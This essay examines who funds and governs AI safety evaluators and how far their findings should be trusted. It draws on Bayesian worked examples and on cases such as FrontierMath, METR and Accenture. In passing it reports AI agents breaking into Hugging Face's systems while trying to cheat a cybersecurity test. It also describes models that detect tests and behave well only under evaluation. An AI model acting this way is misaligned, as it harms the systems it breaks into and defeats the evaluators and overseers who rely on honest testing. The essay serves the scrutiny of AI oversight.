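# Who funds and governs AI safety evaluators, and whether their findings are believed

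## What AI safety evaluation bodies do and who has to believe them

An AI safety evaluation body, or evaluator, tests advanced AI systems or examines the companies that build them, and reports on their dangers to people who cannot check for themselves. A developer is a company that trains such systems. Developers run many safety tests of their own, but an evaluator is separate from the developer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

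A hospital that buys an AI system can learn within a week whether it writes decent letters, but it could use the system for years without finding out whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to AI models and puts regulators in much the same position as customers, since they too must act on public signals such as test scores, incident reports and press coverage. The paper assumes this in its computer simulation of the AI market and does not test it, but the assumption is hard to dispute. A year without incidents can follow a careless safety test as well as a careful one, so readers can seldom judge an evaluator by its record. They instead ask who did the test, who paid for it and who could have stopped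 its publication.

Those questions became pressing in September 2026, after a summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. At the end of the month, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits their companies to working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

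### What an evaluator examines

Much of the work tests what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its approach in 2024, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff first trace a path to harm, such as an inexperienced person attacking critical infrastructure through its computers, then identify a capability that would remove an obstacle on that path and design tests for it. The simplest tests take a few days. They put questions to the model and have a second model grade the answers against a rubric written by experts. More elaborate tests give the model software tools and require it to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists also probe the model by hand, and human-uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

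AISI advised against making strong claims based on the automated tests alone. For the worst harms, evaluators cannot safely run the real experiment, so they have to use a harmless substitute, and somebody must judge whether it is close enough to the real thing.

Safeguards are measures a developer adds, such as training the model to refuse requests, to keep the public from using a dangerous capability. They need separate tests, in which the evaluator tries to get around them. A model may contain extensive knowledge about pathogens and still refuse nearly every request for help, so a report that it "passed" means little until the reader knows whether the evaluator measured the knowledge or the refusals. Some evaluators also look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things that nobody asked for. Others examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

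Results often reach the public in a system card, a report that the developer publishes with a new model. The card may mention outside findings but give few details of how the testers reached them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's concession in his essay that, although Anthropic's cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Some evaluators avoid this problem by publishing their full reports on their own websites.

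Even a full report has limits. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an evaluator to certify a system as safe, and the people NPR interviewed two years later were not much more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was very difficult to show that results apply much beyond the particular settings of a test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behavior. Still, Mallen credited the work with fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they cheat at a task, are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it.

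### Testing a model and auditing a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms. To verify is to check whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. To evaluate is to measure or analyse a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment involves either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For frontier AI, the paper's definition also requires the auditor to come from outside the company and have deep, secure access to information the company does not publish.

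Suppose a developer claims that its public model refuses to help with pathogens, and that only twenty employees can use the version that does not refuse. A tester can examine the first claim by sending the public model thousands of requests. The model's answers are no evidence about the second, so an auditor has to read access logs, interview engineers, and perhaps find out what happened the last time somebody broke the access rule. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a finding about one component as a verdict on the whole organisation. They also point out that a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. One example is the Hugging Face break-in, which *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, attributes to internal OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

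Audits vary in how much they take on trust, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at level one and judged levels three and four not yet feasible. Several of the paper's more than forty authors work for organisations that would gain from demand for audits, so their case for more audits warrants some caution. That interest hardly affects the definitions, and it would not lead them to rate current practice so low.

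Developers use looser language. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, uses "third-party assessment" for three kinds of work. Outsiders may confirm that the developer's own tests were sound, or study the same question with their own methods. They may also supplement the developer's staff when it lacks expertise or people, which the Forum says is less about evaluating safety claims. In a system card, "third-party assessment" could therefore mean an independent challenge or extra labour, and a reader should find out which.

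The promises made in autumn 2026 are more about auditing than testing. Under the White House accord, an outside evaluator is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, wants embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. Readers have to take more on trust with an audit than with a test, because a rival laboratory can repeat at least some of the tests once a model is on sale, but it cannot repeat an interview with an engineer or inspect a confidential log.

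### Independence and credibility

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI safety, Andrew Freedman told NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside checks on AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and helped document the Hugging Face break-in. Faculty, the commercial consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, leads Accenture's evaluation work at Anthropic. AISI is a government institute and can draw on the state's knowledge of national security threats.

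A body's credibility is the degree to which an audience accepts its findings as competent and honest, and it can be higher or lower than the body deserves. A body has independence in fact if its findings would be the same whoever funded or governed it. It has independence in appearance if an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect that funding or control shaped its findings. AISI drew a similar distinction when it wrote that outside evaluation can remove "real or perceived conflicts or biases". Independence in fact is very hard to observe because nobody can repeat the same evaluation under a different funder and compare the reports. Outsiders therefore look for conflicts of interest, which are financial, professional or political stakes that could sway an evaluator's judgement, whether or not they do.

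Whether an evaluator is independent is a separate question from whether people believe it. For example, a laboratory funded by a bequest might report, correctly and under no pressure, that a new model is harmless. If its director used to work for the model's developer, newspapers might still assume that she was doing her old friends a favour. A famous accounting firm paid by the same developer might quietly drop an embarrassing test and pass the model, and investors might accept the report because they know the firm's name.

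Real evaluators are harder to classify. METR takes no fees from developers, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and subsidised computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that it shares a building with some of their staff, and that some of the people on one project have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These disclosures make METR look less independent, but they also help readers judge how independent it is. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools, and NPR found no acknowledgement of the potential conflict in either company's press release.

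Two remedies recur in proposals for such bodies: independent funding and joint governance. An independently funded body takes no money from the parties it evaluates, or takes their money only through a channel they do not control. In a jointly governed body, two or more parties with different interests share the board, budget or staff, and none of them can direct the body alone. A body can have one without the other. For example, if developers and consumer groups held equal numbers of seats on the board, but each developer paid the body directly for its own tests, the body would be jointly governed but not independently funded.

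### Three audiences with different fears

The public mostly fears that an evaluator found something bad and the company covered it up. Governments fear capture, in which an evaluator comes to serve those it is supposed to check. Developers fear that evaluators will leak their secrets, misunderstand their systems or decide on their conclusions in advance.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders have little evidence for deciding which account is right. The company may have been protecting its secrets as any employer might, but if the two men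 are right, staff have learned that talking to evaluators can get them fired, and evaluators who depend on candid staff will find out less.

Governments may suspect that the industry has captured its evaluators. The White House accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and leaves the signatories to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. Experts have also objected that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A government institute is not entirely free of this suspicion either. AISI has described itself as a "constructive partner" to developers, which will reassure a company deciding whether to share an unreleased model but may trouble a legislator who wants to know if the company needs restraining.

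A government may also suspect that an evaluator is controlled by another state. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan for slowing AI an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude the country from global AI governance. The quote is polemical and second-hand, and it criticizes the whole plan, of which evaluators are one part. But it suggests how Beijing might receive a finding from a body that answers only to Washington or London. A state institute's access to national-security expertise, which makes it useful at home, gives rival states a reason to distrust it.

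Developers' worries about leaks have some basis. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, so an evaluator may need to see, and want to publish, what the company most wants to protect. The Frontier Model Forum adds that detailed documentation of safeguards could help an attacker defeat them. The Forum also says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that differences in method make their results hard to compare. A developer could reasonably fear that its verdict will depend on which assessor it gets. To address the fear of bias, Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, with protection against pressure to change the conclusions. A suspicious public could still see this as a chance for companies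 to soften the report.

The audiences for evaluations differ most clearly over evaluators who used to work for developers. A former employee knows how companies train and monitor models, which records ought to exist, and how to handle confidential material. This reassures the developer about the evaluator's competence and, to some extent, about leaks. The public may see the same person as a friend of the company who perhaps owns shares in it or hopes to return. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the UK government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. An outright ban would therefore exclude many of the most capable people in a small field. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between industry and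 audit work, in either direction. A longer period reduces the suspicion of favouritism, but it also makes the recruit's knowledge of how frontier models are built more out of date.

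## Working out how much a finding should change a sceptic's mind

A reader who suspects an evaluator of going easy on a developer can still use its report. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows how much the report should change the reader's mind. The calculation needs the reader's starting belief, how often the evaluator passes models that meet the safety standard, and how often it passes models that do not (a false pass).

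### A pass and a fail from two evaluators

Suppose that, of 1,000 models, 800 meet the standard ("good" models) and 200 don't ("bad" models). A reader who knows nothing else about a model should put the chance that it is good at 80%. A rigorous evaluator passes 95% of good models and 10% of bad ones, while a lenient evaluator passes 99% of good models and 50% of bad ones.

The rigorous evaluator passes 760 good models and 20 bad ones, so a model with its pass is good in 760 cases out of 780, or about 97%. The lenient evaluator passes 792 good models and 100 bad ones, and its pass raises the reader's belief only to about 89%. In symbols, where G means that the model is good, B that it is bad, and the vertical bar means "given":

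P(G | pass) = P(G) × P(pass | G) ÷ ( P(G) × P(pass | G) + P(B) × P(pass | B) )

P(B | fail) = P(B) × P(fail | B) ÷ ( P(B) × P(fail | B) + P(G) × P(fail | G) )

| Result | Good models | Bad models | What the reader should believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, rigorous evaluator | 760 | 20 | 97% that the model is good |
| Pass, lenient evaluator | 792 | 100 | 89% that the model is good |
| Fail, rigorous evaluator | 40 | 180 | 82% that the model is bad |
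| Fail, lenient evaluator | 8 | 100 | 93% that the model is bad |

The arithmetic is easier in odds. A belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rigorous evaluator is 9.5 times as likely to pass a good model as a bad one (95% divided by 10%), so its pass multiplies the odds by 9.5, to 38 to 1. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. For the lenient evaluator it is only 1.98. A sceptic who starts at 30% and uses the same multipliers ends at about 80% after a rigorous pass and 46% after a lenient one. People who start with different beliefs can therefore agree on a report's likelihood ratio and still disagree about the model.

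Whether the report matters also depends on what its reader has to decide. Suppose a regulator thinks that approving a bad model is ten times as bad as refusing a good one. It should approve only when the odds that the model is good are at least 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. If it starts at 80%, it would refuse without a report. A pass from a lenient evaluator raises its belief only to 89%, and a fail lowers it, so neither result changes the decision. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general rule that the required strength of evidence depends on the starting odds and on how much worse one error is than the other. Here the starting odds are 4 to 1, so a pass must multiply them by at least 2.5 to change the decision.

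### Findings against interest

The lenient evaluator's fail is strong evidence because it fails only 8 of 800 good models, while the rigorous evaluator fails 40. If the developer pays for the test and wants a pass, the evaluator has reported a fail despite that pressure, and a real defect is the most likely explanation. Similarly, a pass is strong evidence when the funder wants a fail. If campaigners against AI funded an evaluator that passed half of good models and 1% of bad ones, the reader should still think a model that failed was probably good (67%), but should be 99.5% sure that a model that passed was good.

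Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, gave an early formal treatment of this idea. He showed that a rational decision maker with only imperfect advice sometimes does best to seek out a biased adviser, even when biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser who usually favours a plan opposes it, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not have given.

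But the lenient evaluator seldom gives that warning. In the example, it lets through 80 more bad models and 32 more good ones than the rigorous evaluator does. For a customer who will use any model that has not failed, the lenient evaluator is the better choice only if losing a good model does more than 2.5 times as much harm as using a bad one. Few people who worry about catastrophic harm would accept that ratio.

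Leniency also has to come from bias rather than carelessness. An evaluator that passes nine models in ten at random is lenient, but its fails are random too, so they aren't evidence of anything. The reader must also know which findings serve the interests of whoever reports them. A developer that announces its new model is alarmingly good at hacking is also advertising how powerful the model is, even though the announcement can look like a confession. I would count it as a finding against interest only if the developer stood to lose by it, for instance by having to delay the release.

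An interested party may also be able to choose how lenient the test will be. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) describes a prosecutor who designs an investigation but must by law report its full outcome. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always found the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60%, even though she knows why he designed it that way. Any defendant she acquits is certain to be innocent.

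By the same reasoning, a developer facing the 91% regulator would choose a test that passes every good model and 40% of bad ones. The regulator would approve 880 models in 1,000, compared with 800 under a perfect test. If the regulator required 98%, the false-pass rate could be at most about 8%. An audience that is harder to convince gets a better test, provided it knows the false-pass rate and the developer cannot hide the result.

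### Two evaluators with one blind spot

Suppose a second lenient evaluator also passes the model. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second catches half of the 100 bad models that the first one passed, and the reader should be about 94% sure that the model is good. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second catches none of them and the reader stays at 89%. A correlation of one half gives about 91%. The regulator with the 91% threshold would approve after two independent passes and refuse after two identical ones, so it needs to know how correlated the evaluators' mistakes are as well as how accurate each one is.

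Evaluators with the same funder may share a reluctance to upset it, and evaluators who trained in the same laboratory may overlook the same dangers. Evaluators may also share a method. Kaur compared two widely used public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that both cover a narrow range of requests and partly overlap. Two evaluators who ran one set each would partly be repeating the same test. Prompts within a single set also overlap, because authors often write them as variations on a template. By Kaur's formula, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, provide about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

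The model itself can be the common cause if it can tell when it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes testing as a game in which the evaluator tests one copy of an AI and then decides whether to release a second copy, which can defect if it knows the test is over. If a tenth of bad models recognise every test and behave well in it, no number of honest, separately funded evaluators can multiply the odds by more than ten. The reader in the example can then never get past about 98%.

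A second opinion can even do harm. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an ally who knows less, a more biased adviser who knows more, or both. For some levels of bias, she does best to consult only the better-informed adviser, because he would stop being truthful if she consulted the ally too. If his bias is greater still, she does better to consult only the ally. The model is about politics, but a regulator faces a similar choice between a developer's own engineers and outsiders whose aims are closer to the regulator's but who have seen less.

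### What to infer from silence

Suppose that the rigorous evaluator tests half of all models, picked at random, and that developers withhold every failing report. A reader looks up a model and finds no report. Among the 800 good models, 400 were never tested and 20 failed, so 420 have no report. Among the 200 bad models, 100 were never tested and 90 failed, so 190 have no report. The missing report alone therefore lowers the probability that the model is good from 80% to 420 out of 610, or about 69%.

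The size of the drop depends on how common testing is. If the evaluator tested only one model in ten, silence would lower the figure from 80% to about 79%. If the reader knew that this model had been tested, silence would mean it had failed, and the figure would fall to 18%. Readers would therefore learn a good deal from a public list of tests, with each entry made before the result is known, even if developers kept the right to withhold reports.

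*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the economic theory on this subject into two families: models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it, and models in which they can say whatever they like. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) belongs to the first family. In it, a careful reader assumes the worst about anything an interested party leaves out. The developer with the best result therefore publishes it, the one with the next-best result publishes so that readers won't assume it is worse than it is, and so on until only those with the worst results have nothing to gain by publishing. A reader who knows what the facts could be and what each party wants may not need competing sources.

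In AI evaluation this process stops early, because a developer with a bad report can look like one that never commissioned a test. Developers can also publish selectively. Dave and colleagues assume in their simulation of the AI market that a published score never falls, since companies report their best result so far. In the example, a developer could hire two lenient evaluators with independent errors and publish a pass if it got at least one. Three quarters of bad models would get a published pass this way. A reader who knew of the arrangement should put the probability that the model is good at 84%, but one who saw only the published pass would put it at 89%.

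### When nobody can check the message

Some findings reach the public as bare statements, for example that a company's access controls are adequate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses messages that are free to send and that the audience cannot verify. Suppose a developer knows its model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and the public reacts according to the risk it expects. The developer always wants a reaction 10 points milder than the risk warrants. If the public believed exact figures, the developer would understate the risk by 10 points, so the public cannot believe them.

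The developer can credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 70. The public reacts to "below 70" as if the risk were 35 and to "above 70" as if it were 85. A developer whose risk is exactly 70 would like a reaction of 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either message. At any other level of risk, the developer prefers the honest message. If it wanted a reaction 25 points below the true risk instead of 10, no message would convey anything.

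Crawford and Sobel proved the general version, in which the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof but confirmed the theorem. Under some further assumptions, the audience does better the closer its interests are to the sender's. A vague assurance may therefore be the most that anyone could believe from an auditor with a stake in the result. To learn more, the audience needs an auditor whose interests are closer to its own or evidence that somebody else can check.

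### Setting interested parties against each other

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between sources does not generally protect a naive or poorly informed audience, but that it can if the sources' interests are sufficiently opposed. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that using opposed parties also gives investigators more incentive to look for evidence. If an investigator's reward depends only on the decision that follows, finding evidence on both sides may earn him nothing extra, because the two findings may cancel out. With two investigators on opposite sides, each gains by finding evidence that helps his own. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that also reward the information itself, and concludes that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial experts.

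An AI version would pay one team to argue that a model meets the standard and another to argue that it does not. The theory works best when both teams can investigate, but developers control access to unreleased models, internal logs and staff. A critic who can test only the public version may miss an important defect, and the developer's case then wins because no informed opponent has challenged it. Funding both sides would not fix this unless they also had equal access.

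### When the reader does not know the error rates

The worked example assumes that the reader knows the evaluator's error rates, which real readers almost never do. Suppose the reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be the rigorous one or the lenient one. A pass then multiplies the odds by about 3.2 and leaves the reader 93% sure. If the evaluator is in fact rigorous, its pass should have multiplied the odds by 9.5, but it had much less effect because the evaluator could not show how good it was. Readers have reason to doubt an evaluator's rigour, since Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may drift into "rubber stamping".

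An evaluator can also be lenient without being biased. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of giving none in 520 independent prompts. An honest tester who passed every model that gave no harmful answers in such a test would wrongly pass models like this one more often than the lenient evaluator in the example. If the question is whether the developer has halved the rate of harmful answers, a test that finds none needs 458 prompts to multiply the odds of safety by ten when the higher rate is one in 100, and about 46,000 when it is one in 10,000. Kaur assumes these harm rates because developers have published few real ones, but the conclusion that small tests provide little evidence about rare harms does not depend on the exact figures.

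Finding a single harmful answer can count in a model's favour. If an unacceptable model would give about five harmful answers in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three, then finding only one makes it more likely that the model is acceptable. To interpret the number of failures, the reader also needs to know how many an unacceptable model would have produced.

Evaluators could measure some of this, for example by running the test on a model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often the test finds it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. How often the test flags acceptable models matters just as much. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its result gives no evidence about whether a model is safe.

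*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) proposes scoring the evaluators. An auditor would secretly sample cases from a system's ordinary use, so that the system could not behave better for the audit, and compare the failure rate with the one the evaluator had certified. The scoring rule penalises the square of the error, so an evaluator gets the best expected score by stating the true rate. But if the system can spot the audited cases and behave better in them, the same rule rewards evaluators for reporting a misleadingly low failure rate. The method also works only for failures frequent enough to count, so it cannot cover the catastrophes that matter most.

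Where no such score exists, disclosure can help a reader judge which way an evaluator is likely to err and whether two evaluators are likely to make the same mistakes, although it doesn't provide an error rate. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists what a report should disclose, including how the auditors were paid, what their contract stopped them from saying, whether they had an incentive to find flaws, and who reviewed the work.

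Even with good disclosure, readers may not adjust by the right amount. In an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh, decision makers only partly discounted a biased expert's recommendations. Disclosing the expert's incentives could improve communication but did not guarantee unbiased advice. Deep distrust can even reverse the effect of a finding. A reader who believes an evaluator exists to give cover to bad models, and passes them more readily than good ones, should worry more after a pass. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a similar reversal in politics, where negative information about a candidate can strengthen a voter's good opinion, and shows that this can happen in a model of rational choice.

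## Choosing where the money comes from

Few evaluators can show how often they are wrong, so outsiders tend to judge them by who funds them. Support can come from the developer being evaluated (as fees or free use of its models), from philanthropists, from a government, or from customers who buy the evaluator's other products or services. Each source gives someone a way to pressure the evaluator and makes a different audience suspicious.

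*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside organisations. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and developers fund some of them. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders also recurs.

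Some of that repetition would happen by chance, because with few evaluators and few funders, even a random draw would link some funders to several evaluators. The researchers compared the concentration they observed with what chance alone would produce, and found it significantly greater. Luck therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a funder may recur because no one else is interested, and the comparison can't show that any funder changed a finding.

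The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed payments from developers would make the real network less independent than it appears, and undisclosed gifts from small donors would make it less concentrated. The study also omits evaluations that no developer cited. The 68% figure is a share of the number of evaluations, not of the work or money that went into them.

### Fees from the developer

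A developer that pays for its own evaluation can put pressure on the evaluator without making a threat, because it can hire another one next time. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small and could come to depend on one company's regular contracts to survive. They add that studies of financial auditing have found such incentives bias findings towards what management wants. The public is the audience most likely to object to developer-funded evaluations, since it already suspects a cover-up.

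Fees still have advantages. The company that creates the risk pays for checking it, the evaluator's income grows with the amount of work, and the evaluator doesn't have to persuade a donor that the work matters. Legislators have also accepted developers hiring their own auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

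Anthropic's agreement with Accenture, announced on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), is also funded by fees. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That figure is not Accenture's fee. If Accenture invests $1 billion of its own money, it will want to earn it back, and AI developers are the obvious customers. The agreement is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic,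 but a reputation for harsh reports might make those clients harder to win.

### The FrontierMath case

A developer's money can damage the credibility of a respected test, as Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, learned in 2024 and 2025. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the work only after this announcement, in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper.

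In January 2025, critics on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's part in the project. OpenAI also turned out to have access to most of the problems and their solutions, which no rival developer had. A company with the answers could train its model on them. It could also use the problems to decide which version of a model to keep, which would be harder to detect.

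Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, conceded that Epoch should have been more open. He said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set OpenAI had not seen so that it could check results independently. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch cautioned that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a different set of problems. The public model was also not the one from December, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

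No evidence has emerged that OpenAI's money changed a problem or a score. The damage came from the combination of payment, privileged access and lack of disclosure. In December 2024 a reader would have taken the 25% as a result on a neutral test. If one sentence had disclosed the funder, that reader would have known to wait for Epoch's own check. A promise not to train on the answers was weak protection because Epoch could not verify it.

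Epoch AI still works for OpenAI. Its *Funders* page lists the original FrontierMath work and two further FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. On the same page, Epoch commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any data access agreement with industry, and lists full editorial independence among the things it looks for in a partnership. The commitment to disclose data access addresses the part of the 2024 arrangement that did the most harm. Epoch can keep that commitment only if it refuses contracts that forbid disclosure, which is partly a matter of publication terms.

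### Free models and computing credits

METR takes no fees from developers, but they subsidise its computing by giving it free tokens, the small units of text by which they charge for using their models. METR says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided tokens and access.

A developer could stop giving METR free tokens, which would cost METR money, or withdraw its access to unreleased models, which money could not replace. People who hear that METR takes nothing from AI companies may also feel misled when they learn about the tokens. But if an evaluator paid full price, its donors' money would go to the companies it tests, and a free token costs a developer less than its list price.

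An evaluator has to run a developer's model to test it, so giving it free tokens for that purpose is similar to letting an inspector into a factory. METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering. Those tokens are an ordinary subsidy, because METR could buy the service from anyone or do without it.

An evaluator that gets free access to a developer's products can at least publish an estimate of what that access is worth. *Financial Transparency*, from MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, lists free access to OpenAI's products as a donation worth an estimated $120,000. If evaluators did the same for each developer, readers could compare the subsidy with the evaluator's whole budget, and its board could work out what losing the subsidy would cost.

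### Philanthropy

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $17 million from a group of donors who fund large projects together. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the $71 million as commitments and doubles it to get an annual figure of $142 million. The doubled figure is a poor guide to METR's income, because donors often pay a commitment over several years and METR may not raise as much in the next six months.

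METR needs a lot of money partly because it competes with developers for staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says METR must follow the newest safety research to judge developers' arguments, so it must hire people who might otherwise work for the developers. Recent donations haven't solved the hiring problem, since Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites her as saying that METR was struggling to find enough researchers. The money does give METR some freedom, as Anthropic has discussed embedded evaluation with METR on the basis that METR would use its own funds.

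A donor can threaten to stop giving, or can lose interest. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for a large system of evaluators. But a foundation has no model to sell and can pay for work that no developer would commission. *Why donate?* explains that METR refuses gifts made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction, which blocks one indirect route for developers' money.

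An evaluator that takes no money from AI developers can still have financial ties to them, because its donors can own shares in developers. Protos reports, without having checked it, a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR ultimately relies on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz replied that his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. His foundation supports Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, whose head, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR's published list of donors does not name Coefficient Giving or Moskovitz's foundation, but the list is incomplete and includes funds that pool many people's money.

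Moskovitz's reply answers the charge of personal profit, but a foundation that holds shares in a developer still has a financial stake, because it can give away more if the developer prospers. How much this matters depends on how much of the evaluator's budget the foundation provides and whether anyone at the foundation has a say in the evaluator's work. An evaluator could settle much of the argument by asking its large donors to declare their holdings in developers and publishing the answers.

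### Donors and evaluators who share a view of AI

Another objection to philanthropy is that evaluators are funded by people who think AI could be catastrophic and attract staff who think the same, and both donors and staff would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was slight. Several of METR's donors, for example, have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a great deal of money into AI risk. Developers and politicians who doubt the danger make this objection most readily.

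The same donors also fund organisations that readers might use to check an evaluator's claims. Coefficient Giving gave about 96% of the roughly $50 million in donations for which Epoch lists amounts. It also gave MATS more than $15 million in 2025. It is the main funder of Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, according to the outlet's *Editorial standards and ethics*. An evaluator's report, Epoch's data and Transformer are therefore not three unconnected sources for the same claim.

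One reply is that a shared outlook affects some findings more than others. An alarmed evaluator may be too ready to report danger, but then its reassuring findings deserve extra weight, just as a fail from a lenient evaluator does. METR has published at least one result that an organisation trying to make AI look powerful would have had little reason to publicise. Its randomised trial found that experienced software developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them.

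METR's donors are also more varied than the objection suggests, and include AISI, the Pew and Packard foundations, and traders at the firm Jane Street. And many tests leave evidence that a hostile reader can examine, whatever the testers believe.

The reply is weaker on the choice of what to test. METR's stated purpose is to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. A donor who cared more about discrimination or lost jobs would have paid for different tests, and honest reporting by METR doesn't make up for their absence. A new body could recruit a funder with different worries or let sceptics propose some of the tests, either of which would do more than a general assurance of open-mindedness.

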